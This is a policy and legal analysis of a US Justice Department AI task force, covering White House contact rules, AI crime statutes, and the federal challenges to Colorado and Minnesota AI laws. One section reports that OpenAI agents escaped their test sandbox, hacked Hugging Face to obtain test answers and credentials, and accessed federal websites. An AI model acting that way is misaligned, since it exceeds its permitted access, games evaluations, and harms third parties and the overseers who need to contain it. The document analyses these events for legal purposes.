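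Under Garland's version, the department tells the White House about a pending or possible case only when the information is important for the president's duties and sharing it is appropriate from a law enforcement perspective. The first contact about a criminal case must be between the Attorney General or Deputy Attorney General on one side and the president, the vice president or the most senior White House lawyers on the other. For a civil enforcement case, the Associate Attorney General may also make the first contact. These officials can then name subordinates to continue the conversation. Discussions of general policy, legislation or budgets need not follow this route.

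If the department applies these rules to the task force, Woodward may raise a civil case with the White House but not a criminal one. Weiss may raise either kind only if a superior has already started the conversation and chosen him to continue it. Clayton is not one of the White House officials who can make first contact. A standing link between the two groups would therefore be suitable for discussing policy but would not be enough, on its own, for questions about a named suspect.

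Two features of the arrangement make that line less clear. First, the contact policy has traditionally made an exception for national security matters, on which the department and the president's security staff need to talk quickly and often. Many of the task force's investigations will involve foreign states and so could fall under it, though the exception does not normally extend to cases already in court. Second, Clayton is both director of national intelligence and Trump's chief adviser on AI. Prosecutors routinely share information with intelligence agencies in hacking cases, so a call from him in the first role might be normal, while the same call in the second might break the rules.

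#### Pressure on prosecutors

The limits are departmental policy, and a president who ignores them breaks no statute. Congress has, however, made it a crime for a president to ask the Internal Revenue Service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. In December 2021, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required the Attorney General to log certain contacts with the White House, but the Senate never voted on it.

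Critics have reason to worry about how a standing channel might be used. In September 2025 Trump publicly urged Bondi to act against three of his opponents: James Comey, a former FBI director; Letitia James, the attorney general of New York; and Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California. Five days later, a prosecutor whom Trump had just put in charge of the US attorney's office in eastern Virginia obtained an indictment of Comey. A judge dismissed it in November because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful.

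Blanche, who was Bondi's deputy at the time, has faced questions about his independence. In May 2026 Schiff (2026), in *Letter from Sen. Schiff and Colleagues to Lauria on Blanche Recusals*, asked the department's chief ethics official about reports that Blanche, against ethics officials' advice, had not withdrawn from matters involving Trump, his former client. Schiff is not a neutral observer, and his letter requests information but makes no finding.

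A closer comparison is Joint Task Force Vanguard, which shows how quickly the department can form a team of prosecutors to carry out a White House policy. Talking Points Memo's *DOJ Taps Gang, Terrorism Prosecutors to Crack Down on Political Groups* reports that the department confirmed it had started the task force in March 2026 in response to a presidential security memorandum. Talking Points Memo regards the memorandum as an attack on the president's political opponents, whereas the administration says its purpose is to counter domestic terrorism and organized political violence.

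With AI, the pressure might come from commercial interests. The White House Force's members have to deal with the same few companies that prosecutors may investigate. For example, one of those companies might be negotiating with the White House over access to its newest model while a US attorney examines its statements to investors. An official might ask the liaison whether the investigation could wait, or mention that a rival deserved a closer look. Either request could affect a cautious prosecutor, even if it didn't sound like an order.

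Defenders of the arrangement can reply that presidents are entitled to set law enforcement policy and do so through coordination. Bondi told employees in the Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Zealous Advocacy on Behalf of the United States* (2025) that the president sets the interests and overall policy of the United States. The Supreme Court went further in *Trump v. United States* (2024), holding that the president has exclusive authority over the department's investigative and prosecutorial functions and may discuss possible prosecutions with its officials.

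The reply works well for policy. A president can legitimately call for more cases against foreign hackers, and the White House Force can help choose what types of targets to pursue. The reply is much weaker for individual cases. Even if the Constitution allows a president to discuss one, the contact rules exist because defendants and the public need to trust that evidence decided the outcome. Bondi's memo offers little protection here because it contains no instructions for a junior lawyer who is asked about a particular suspect by a White House aide.

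A single channel could make improper contact easier to prevent. If every message had to go through Woodward or Weiss, they could keep a log and send questions about specific cases to the Attorney General and the White House's lawyers. But the risk would grow if the channel only added more officials who felt free to call. The published accounts of the October memo don't mention a log or any restatement of the contact rules. Trump has pressured the department without a liaison, so the new channel probably matters most for requests from his staff and other members of the White House Force, which the public would be less likely to see.

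### An invented case: extortion of a hospital

This case is invented, but its steps follow the department's usual practice. A criminal group abroad uses an AI agent to search for weak points in American hospitals. The group picks a hospital in Omaha, Nebraska, clones the voice of its technology manager and persuades the help desk to reset a password. The agent then copies patient records and encrypts the originals so that staff cannot read them. A chatbot uses fluent English to demand $4 million in cryptocurrency. A clinic in Atlanta suffers the same attack two days later.

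The hospital calls the FBI's Omaha office, which opens an investigation under its existing authority and needs no permission from the task force. The FBI usually gives one field office the lead on each ransomware group, so agents elsewhere may take over if they already know this group. The task force could help indirectly if it had made attacks on hospitals a priority, because FBI managers might then assign more people.

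Agents trace the chatbot to an account with an American AI company. A prosecutor in the Nebraska US attorney's office asks a judge for a warrant to obtain the account's stored conversations. The prosecutor and the agents decide what to ask for, and the judge decides whether they have shown probable cause. Because a prosecutor in Omaha may never have needed such a request before, the task force might provide a standard one that lists the useful records, such as the chatbot's tool calls (the log of actions it took in other software).

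Three offices now have an interest in the case. The US attorneys in Nebraska and northern Georgia each have a victim in their district, and the Criminal Division's computer crime specialists have been following the group for months. The task force could bring them together and propose that Nebraska lead with help from the Criminal Division, while Georgia adds its evidence. If Georgia refused, the Deputy Attorney General would have to decide. The National Security Division would join if intelligence suggested that a foreign government directed the group, and some charges would then need that division's approval.

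The investigators must also decide whether to disrupt the group before they charge anyone. The FBI did this with the Hive ransomware gang, whose victims included hospitals. Agents secretly entered Hive's network in July 2022, took its decryption keys and gave them to victims, who avoided about $130 million in ransom payments. The department announced the operation in January 2023. In the Omaha case, early disruption could restore patient care within days, but it might also warn the suspects and lead them to destroy evidence.

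Private companies could complicate that choice. In August 2026 Trump authorized a programme under which companies may conduct surveillance and disruptive cyber operations against certain transnational criminal organizations under federal direction. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security lead the programme. *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026) noted that key details were still to come. If a company in the programme were about to disable the server that the FBI was secretly monitoring, the task force could raise the conflict, but the officials running the programme would have to order the company to stop.

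Meanwhile, the White House Force asks about the attack. The liaison can explain how the group used AI and whether other hospitals should check their help desks. Then a member asks the department to delay any indictment for two weeks, because the State Department is negotiating with the country where the suspects live. The reason could be sound, but the request concerns a particular criminal case. Under Garland's version of the contact rules, Woodward and Weiss should therefore refer it to the Attorney General or Deputy Attorney General, who would discuss it with the White House's lawyers. If they approved the delay, they would tell the US attorney.

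The AI company's staff had received two warnings about the account and left it open. The task force could also help prosecutors judge whether the company's controls were reasonable and whether anyone there knowingly assisted the group. If the evidence showed only carelessness, prosecutors would probably treat the company as a witness. The US attorney or the division handling that part of the case would decide how to treat the company, unless a more senior official intervened.

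The Nebraska prosecutors eventually identify two suspects and prepare charges for computer intrusion, extortion and fraud. Under a policy from May 2022, they must consult the Criminal Division's computer crime section before charging an intrusion. If the section advises against the charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General and in some cases obtain the Deputy's approval. The task force could recommend how the indictment should describe the role of AI, so that prosecutors elsewhere use similar language.

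The US attorney then decides whether to ask a grand jury for an indictment. The department generally requires admissible evidence that will probably be enough to win a conviction and keep it on appeal. At least 12 of the grand jury's 16 to 23 members must agree to indict, and the task force has no vote. Prosecutors might keep the indictment secret, hoping to arrest the suspects when they travel. They could also go to court to recover any ransom investigators had traced.

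After prosecutors file a charge, the case may not advance for years. In July 2024 a grand jury in Kansas indicted Rim Jong Hyok, whom prosecutors accused of working with a North Korean military intelligence unit to extort American hospitals. The Justice Department had already recovered about $500,000 in ransom payments and laundered cryptocurrency in a related investigation. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information about Rim, who was believed to be in North Korea, where American authorities could not arrest him.

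## The laws the task force can use and the conduct it targets

The charges in the Omaha case would rest on laws that Congress wrote long before chatbots existed, and so will most charges in the task force's real cases. Wire fraud became a federal crime in 1952, and the main computer intrusion statute dates from 1986. A prosecutor must normally prove the same facts, known as the elements of the offence, whether or not a crime involves AI.

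The department defined the task force's three target groups by who they are, but criminal statutes mostly depend on what a person did. A North Korean hacker who extorts an American hospital could fall into two of the groups, as both a state-sponsored actor and part of a transnational criminal organization. The third group, individuals and companies engaged in fraud "or other unlawful conduct", is broad enough to include almost any offender.

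Prosecutors can use the three cybercrime statutes in Trump's June order, as well as laws against spying, smuggling and defrauding the government. J News Network's account of the launch mentions no statutes.

### Foreign states and the people they sponsor

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 covers the theft of AI technology for a foreign government. Prosecutors must prove that the stolen information was a trade secret, meaning that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it and that it was valuable because others didn't know it. They must also prove that the defendant knowingly took or copied it without permission, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or its agent. The maximum sentence is 15 years per count.

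If the foreign link is hard to prove, prosecutors can charge ordinary trade secret theft, which carries up to 10 years in prison. They must show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner.

In January 2026, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of each offence. The evidence included his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, in which he wrote of helping China match international levels of computing power. This helped prosecutors because it connected the copied files to a government as well as to his own start-up.

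Export law applies when a buyer abroad pays for the technology instead of stealing it. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, prosecutors must prove that the defendant wilfully exported a controlled item without the necessary licence, knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. A separate smuggling statute covers people who knowingly send goods out of the country illegally.

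In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, and had falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. The department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. A later licence would not excuse Hsu, but export crimes depend heavily on rules that the administration can change quickly.

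### Transnational criminal organizations

Belonging to a transnational criminal organization is not in itself a federal crime. Prosecutors charge members with specific crimes, such as hacking or fraud, and often add a conspiracy charge, which requires proof of an agreement to commit the crime. They can also charge members with money laundering if they moved the proceeds to hide the source.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains several intrusion offences. For the broadest, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or entered parts of it that were off limits, and obtained information. This offence covers practically any computer connected to the internet, including many abroad. The basic offence is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in prison. It becomes a felony if the defendant acted for financial gain or to further another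 crime or civil wrong, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. Other parts of the Act cover damage to computers and extortion.

Criminals who use AI to deceive people are more likely to face a charge of wire fraud, with a maximum of 20 years in most cases. Prosecutors must prove four things:

- the defendant took part in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception
- the deception concerned something capable of influencing the victim's decision
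- the defendant intended to defraud
- someone used an interstate or international electronic communication to carry out the scheme

If the defendant knowingly used a real person's identity in the fraud, a conviction for aggravated identity theft adds two years to the sentence. The statute's definition of identity includes a voice print, so prosecutors could argue that it covers a cloned voice. But the Supreme Court held in *Dubin v. United States* (2023) that misuse of the identity must be central to the crime, not just a detail of the billing.

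In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges in Illinois against five people, including two leaders of Pakistani marketing companies, over an alleged $703 million fraud on Medicare. Prosecutors said the group had used AI to make fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive medical products. The group allegedly sold the patients' data to laboratories and equipment suppliers, which billed Medicare. To convict a defendant of health care fraud, prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly and wilfully carried out a scheme to defraud a health insurer or programme. The recordings could help prove deception, but a jury could convict without deciding which software had produced them. It is unclear how far the case has progressed since.

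### Companies and people who commit fraud

Many fraud cases in the third group concern false claims about AI. In securities fraud, prosecutors must prove that the defendant wilfully deceived investors about something important in connection with buying or selling securities. Paul Roberts, the former chief executive of the advertising company Kubient, pleaded guilty to this offence in 2024, and a judge in New York sentenced him to a year and a day in prison in March 2025. Before Kubient went public, Roberts had reported about $1.3 million in revenue for tests of an AI tool meant to detect fraudulent advertising, but Kubient had not carried out the tests.

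In April 2025 prosecutors in the same district charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities and wire fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand. Both cases depend on whether a founder knowingly told investors something false, so prosecutors would not have to settle any difficult question about how an AI system reasons.

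The Civil Division can use the False Claims Act against companies that cheat the government. It must prove that the company made a false claim for payment, or caused someone else to make one, that the falsehood was important to the decision to pay, and that the company acted knowingly. In this Act, "knowingly" also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government does not need to prove an intent to defraud. A losing company pays three times the government's damages plus a penalty for each claim.

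### The 2024 measures on sentences and exports

AI can affect the punishment for a crime even if it makes no difference to guilt. When Lisa Monaco announced her 2024 policy of seeking stiffer sentences, she compared AI to a gun. Courts punish robbery more severely when the robber carries a gun, and she argued that AI could also make a crime more dangerous.

Monaco also wanted the principle in the federal Sentencing Guidelines, the advisory scoring system that judges consult before sentencing. The Justice Department's *Shaping the Department's Artificial Intelligence Efforts*, a summary of her office's work from 2021 to 2025, records that the department pursued an "enhancement specific to AI misuse", which would add points to an offence's score. The guidelines already contain an enhancement for fraud by sophisticated means, and it typically lengthens the recommended sentence by about a quarter.

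The Sentencing Commission, the independent body that writes the federal sentencing guidelines, had not adopted a sentencing enhancement for the use of AI when the November 2025 edition of the guidelines took effect. Prosecutors could still seek longer sentences by arguing that a cloned voice was a "sophisticated means" or by asking the judge to go above the recommended range.

It is less clear whether Monaco's instruction to prosecutors to seek longer sentences still applies. The law firm Covington (2025) still described it as current in February 2025. That month, Bondi issued a general policy on charging and sentencing, which replaced earlier policies that conflicted with it. Seeking a longer sentence doesn't obviously conflict with Bondi's policy, so the instruction may still apply. However, Trump's June order gave priority to AI cases without calling for longer sentences.

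Monaco's other measure made AI the top enforcement priority of the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, the joint export control group. According to the Commerce Department, the strike force's tasks included training field offices and building investigations from intelligence and data analysis. Hsu's conviction shows that prosecutors still pursued illegal chip exports after Trump returned to office, but not whether the strike force kept AI as its top priority.

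### Blanche's case against new AI laws

On 15 September 2026 Blanche told reporters at the White House that "there's a lot of criminal laws" and that the department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke them. He also said he didn't think the department's role was to regulate AI, according to Reuters' *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations* (2026).

An incident at OpenAI soon made his position harder to defend. In late September the company disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, had interacted with federal websites in unexpected ways. During testing, the agents had targeted websites of the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Moon's *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI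 reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reported that the agents had obtained some data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a continuing review of how agents used the internet during training and evaluation, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026).

Blanche nevertheless rejected calls for new regulation. *AG Blanche rejects calls for new AI laws* (Bacall, 2026) reported on 27 September that he argued existing laws gave his department the tools to prosecute bad actors. *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (Charles, 2026) quoted him as saying "We don't need it" about new AI legislation and reported that he favoured cautious enforcement.

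His view resembles his policy on cryptocurrency. As Deputy Attorney General in April 2025, he told prosecutors to focus on criminals, not on the people who create the crypto tools those criminals use. *DOJ's Blanche Says Scrutiny Is On Crypto Crimes, Not Coders* (Keely, 2026) reports that he reaffirmed the directive a year later. The approach makes sense if a tool does only what its user tells it to. It is less helpful when an agent breaks into a website on its own during its maker's tests, because there is no criminal user to pursue.

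In September, Trump defended light AI regulation by pointing to the race with China (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). He had been more ambivalent in July, when he said "We're looking at controls" but worried that restrictions could let China overtake the United States (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*).

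Clayton took a firmer line with the companies in October, five days after Blanche signed the memo. He warned them that they are responsible when their products hack websites, according to *Trump intel chief warns AI firms on hacks* (Bacall, 2026). The warning states a policy that criminal law does not yet support in every case.

### The argument that the law has gaps

The administration faced criticism before the disclosure about federal websites. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Rozen and Alper reported for Reuters in August that Democrats and some of Trump's conservative supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, blamed the president's ties to the technology industry for the government's limited response.

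Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Lieu says Congress should pass it this year because advanced models are already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a stricter bill, the Secure AI Development Act. It would replace the voluntary model disclosures in Trump's June order with a mandatory National Security Agency review, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

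The best argument for such laws is that when an AI system breaks into computers unprompted, there may be no one to charge. According to an essay on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, OpenAI's AI used exposed logins to enter at least four online services as part of its effort to breach Hugging Face, and a human who did the same would be committing a felony. The felony claim is probably right, since each break-in helped with another, although a single intrusion for no gain might be only a misdemeanour.

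*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this kind of reasoning the "fictive" approach, which means judging an AI's conduct as if the AI had legal duties. This approach lets people call the hack unlawful without treating software as a legal person, but it doesn't give prosecutors a defendant.

Another gap, which Covington noted in 2025, is that the Justice Department has no power to make rules for how companies develop or use AI models. Blanche might well agree, since he says regulation is not the department's role. He is confident in criminal law, but that doesn't settle the dispute over whether anyone else should have that power.

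### Harm that no human intended

The July hack is a good test of both positions because OpenAI's staff apparently did not ask for it. They had told an agent powered by two of the company's most capable models to find known software vulnerabilities (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The agent instead found a flaw in the software meant to confine it, used the flaw to reach the internet, and tried to get the test answers from Hugging Face. It obtained some internal datasets and credentials. According to Mitchell, the model carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks.

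The main difficulty for a prosecutor would be the word "intentionally" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The agent is not a person, and the staff did not mean to enter Hugging Face's computers. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in parts of the Act, and the Senate committee explained that the change was meant to exclude mistaken, inadvertent or careless access. Even the offence of recklessly damaging a computer requires that someone first accessed it intentionally.

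If OpenAI's managers saw and understood the company's security alerts, prosecutors could argue that the managers knew the agents might attack someone. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, cited reports that agents had first crossed the company's internet boundary on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems then flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but evaluations continued each time.

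Knowing about a risk is different from intending a break-in. Courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but the Supreme Court said in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that recklessness and negligence do not meet that standard. Casar's dates would therefore be stronger evidence of carelessness than of a crime, unless a message or witness showed that someone expected the agents to attack outside systems and let the tests run for that reason. The December guidance addresses a company's responsibility for its AI's unplanned acts.

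Other laws give varied results:

| What an AI system does unprompted | Law | Likely result if no human intended it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into another company's server | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | No crime, because nobody intentionally accessed the server |
| Lies to customers to close sales | Wire fraud statute | No crime, because nobody intended to defraud |
| Emails restricted chip designs to an engineer abroad | Export Control Reform Act | No crime without wilfulness, but the Commerce Department may impose a civil penalty |
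| Bills Medicare for treatment that no patient received | False Claims Act | Civil liability if managers recklessly ignored signs that the bills were false |

Blanche's position is therefore strong when people use AI to steal or deceive, but much weaker for accidents. Civil law covers some of what criminal law misses. The government can recover money under the False Claims Act, and a company such as Hugging Face might sue for negligence in a state court. A defender of Blanche could also argue that accidents call for better engineering more than for prison. After the July hack, OpenAI paused some of its AI training for two weeks and announced new security protocols (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

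But those steps came after the damage, and a negligence suit requires a victim who discovers the intrusion and can afford to sue. Congress has gone further with other hazards. Under the Clean Water Act, a company can commit a crime by negligently polluting a river, even if nobody there intended to. The administration has not always thought existing law sufficient for AI, either. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish certain sexual images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI.

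The proposed bills might not have prevented the July hack. OpenAI could evidently stop its training when it chose to, so a law requiring a kill switch might have made little difference unless it also required the company to use the switch after an alert. Warner's mandatory review could have helped if it covered internal testing, but a review just before a model's public release would have come too late.

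## The merger with the unit that challenges state AI laws

Several states have passed laws regulating companies that build or use AI, and some of these laws address harms that federal criminal law barely covers. Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force in January solely to challenge state AI laws in court. In October Blanche merged it into the Super Intelligence Task Force, which mainly coordinates cases against people who misuse AI.

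### The December order and the January memo

Trump ordered the unit's creation on 11 December 2025 in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, House Republicans had earlier added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to that year's budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

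In section 3 of the order, Trump told the Attorney General to establish a task force "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" inconsistent with his policy. Section 2 laid out that policy, which was to sustain American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Bondi had 30 days and issued her memo one day before the deadline.

The Justice Department memo made Bondi or her designee the chair and the Associate Attorney General the vice chair. It also provided for members from the Civil Division and from the offices of the Deputy Attorney General, the Associate Attorney General and the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court. Bondi gave no seat to the Criminal Division, the National Security Division or the FBI, which suited a group meant only to bring civil lawsuits.

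The unit also had to consult four White House officials "from time to time" about state laws that might deserve a challenge: the special adviser for AI and crypto, the president's assistants for science and technology and for economic policy, and the White House counsel. David Sacks, then the special adviser, had defended the order as a way to resist "the most onerous and excessive state regulation", according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

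Trump expected the Commerce Department to help choose targets by publishing a list of burdensome state laws. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules.

Trump told the advisers to leave certain subjects to the states, including child safety and state governments' own use of AI, but he put no such limit on the unit's lawsuits.

### Burdens on interstate commerce

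Trump gave the unit three possible grounds for challenging a state law: it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations preempt it, or it is otherwise unlawful. Under preemption, valid federal law displaces conflicting state law.

The commerce argument starts from Congress's constitutional power to regulate trade among the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred from this power that states may not interfere too much with that trade, even where Congress has passed no law. Courts almost always strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they can also strike down a law that treats local and out-of-state businesses alike, but only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

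State AI laws rarely favour local firms, so the department would usually have to rely on the *Pike* test. It could argue that a developer trains one model and offers it everywhere, so one state's rule changes the product for the whole country. Different state rules would multiply compliance costs, especially for start-ups. Bondi quoted Trump's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

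Pork producers made a similar argument against a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even if the farm is in another state. They lost in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), where the Supreme Court refused to treat a state law as nearly always invalid just because it changes how companies operate in other states. California could use the same reasoning to defend its rules for AI companies that choose to sell there.

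The department could reply that most of the justices in *Ross* left the *Pike* test in place, and that the test suits AI better than pork because a developer may find it far harder to maintain a different model for every state than a farmer would to keep two herds. This argument is weaker against rules that a company can easily follow in one state alone, such as by notifying job applicants only in Colorado or switching off an image tool for users in Minnesota. It is strongest against rules on how companies develop their models, since a company would struggle to apply a state's safety testing rules to only part of a model. Even then, the state could claim a large local benefit if the tests helped to prevent a disaster.

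### Preemption without a federal AI law

The Supreme Court held in *Fidelity Federal v. de la Cuesta* (1982) that federal regulations can displace state law as fully as federal statutes can. The department would have to identify a regulation and show that Congress had given the agency power to issue it. It would then have to show that the agency had validly ruled out state rules on the subject, that a company could not obey both the regulation and the state law, or that the state law obstructed the regulation's purpose.

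The main objection is that few such regulations exist, and an executive order cannot take their place. An order instructs federal officials and cannot by itself void a state statute. Mike Masnick made this point in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025), published the day after Trump signed the order. Major news outlets had reported that the president had blocked state AI laws. The Supreme Court's decision in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) supports Masnick's argument, because it held that federal officials' enforcement priorities and preferences do not displace state law. Trump's preference for minimal burdens therefore cannot displace state law unless Congress, or an agency with the necessary power, turns it into law.

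Defenders of the order can answer that Trump sent lawyers to enforce existing limits on state laws and did not claim that his signature preempted any of them. He also told the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to work on federal positions that might displace state rules later. Some existing federal law already applies to AI products. If a state demanded changes to an AI diagnostic device that the Food and Drug Administration had approved after its most thorough review, the manufacturer would have a good preemption defence. But few federal regulations deal with chatbots or frontier models, so preemption under existing federal law would defeat only a small share of state AI laws.

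Blanche's opposition to new federal AI laws makes preemption harder to argue, because without a federal statute, state laws have little to conflict with. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. By late October Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules.

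### Free speech and other claims

"Otherwise unlawful" covers any other legal objection, including preemption by a statute. The most obvious objection is based on free speech. A company might argue that a state violates the First Amendment by forcing a developer to publish information or change what a chatbot tells users.

Free speech rights belong to the company, so a judge might ask what injury the federal government has suffered. The department can avoid this problem by supporting a company's own lawsuit, as it has done in its two known cases. xAI, Musk's AI company, had started both.

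### The Colorado case

Trump had already criticized Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 in the December order. The law, signed in May 2024, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 and covered AI used in areas such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. It would have required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including disparate impact, which is an unintended difference in results between groups such as men and women.

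xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It made six constitutional claims, including claims under the First Amendment and the Commerce Clause, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. On 24 April the department moved to join the suit. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) reported that this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law, and that the department wanted the court to declare the law invalid and block it.

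The department argued only that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues summarize its two claims in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. First, the department claimed that Colorado was forcing companies to discriminate, because a developer that must prevent unequal results has to track them by race or sex and adjust its system accordingly. Second, it claimed that Colorado was permitting discrimination it favoured, because the law exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

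Colorado had a strong answer to the first claim, because federal law imposes a similar duty. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), employers have faced liability for job requirements that serve no business need and exclude far more people of one race than another. Congress wrote that rule into a statute in 1991. If Colorado's duty is unconstitutional, the federal one may be too. A company can often reduce a disparity by dropping a useless criterion, without treating any applicant differently because of race. The state could defend the exemption by arguing that it had merely declined to punish some private conduct.

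The department's position is nevertheless serious. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the courts would eventually have to decide whether disparate impact rules are compatible with equal protection. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, which suggests the department might get a sympathetic hearing. But a judge who accepted the first claim would be going further than the Supreme Court has.

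The department may also have left the Commerce Clause argument to xAI for a procedural reason. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join a private equal protection suit about race, religion, sex or national origin if the case is of general public importance. The Act has no similar provision for suits about interstate commerce.

#### The pause and the replacement law

Cole reports in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that a judge let the department join the case within hours. The two sides then agreed to a pause, and on 27 April a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court had ruled on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction, a court order blocking the law. Companies would also be safe from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after that ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as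 Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

In May, before the law took effect, Colorado replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. According to Addicting Info, companies must tell people that they use such a system and explain an adverse decision within 30 days. People can ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. The legislature dropped many of the provisions that xAI and the department had attacked.

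The department can count this as a qualified success, but its contribution is uncertain. Industry had criticized the original law from the start, and Colorado had already delayed it. In July, federal officials still cited the repealed law in a new proposal against state AI rules, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

The lawsuit was still open in late October. Courts normally dismiss a challenge to a repealed law if the replacement removes the cause of complaint, so the court may never rule on the department's claims. The US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days to request its injunction after "final adoption of rulemaking" for the old law "or any legislation" that replaced it. The wording is ambiguous about when the 28 days start. They ended months ago if they run from the new law itself, but xAI may still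 have time if they run from the state's rules under that law.

It is also not certain that the AI Litigation Task Force ran the case. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) does not mention the unit. It quotes the heads of the Civil Division, which was a member, and the Civil Rights Division, which was not on Bondi's list. Woodward supervised both divisions, and his office made him the unit's vice chair, so the unit was probably involved.

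### The Minnesota case

Minnesota's House File 1606 prohibits the owners and operators of websites, apps and other programs from letting people use AI to "nudify" a picture of someone. Penalties reach $500,000. According to xAI, a company can be liable even if it neither knew about the image nor intended anyone to make it. The law passed with nearly unanimous support and took effect on 1 August 2026.

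xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment, and asked for emergency relief two days later. A judge refused on 31 July because the company had waited almost three months after the law was signed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

On 18 August the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the department did not take a side on whether the judge should block the law. It argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Its example was an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which it said Minnesota's law would cover and federal law would not. *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (Raw Story,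 2026) reported that the department invoked Trump's December order and warned about harm to national and economic security.

The swimming pool example helps xAI because a law that covers harmless pictures may restrict too much speech. It gives much less support to the preemption argument, because states can usually prohibit more than a federal criminal statute does unless Congress has ruled that out, and a company can obey both laws by following the stricter one.

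The next day, Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison asked the court to dismiss the case. He pointed to the record of xAI's chatbot, Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 of children, in 11 days after xAI added a photo-editing feature. xAI says its policies forbid users to make nude or sexualized images of real people without consent.

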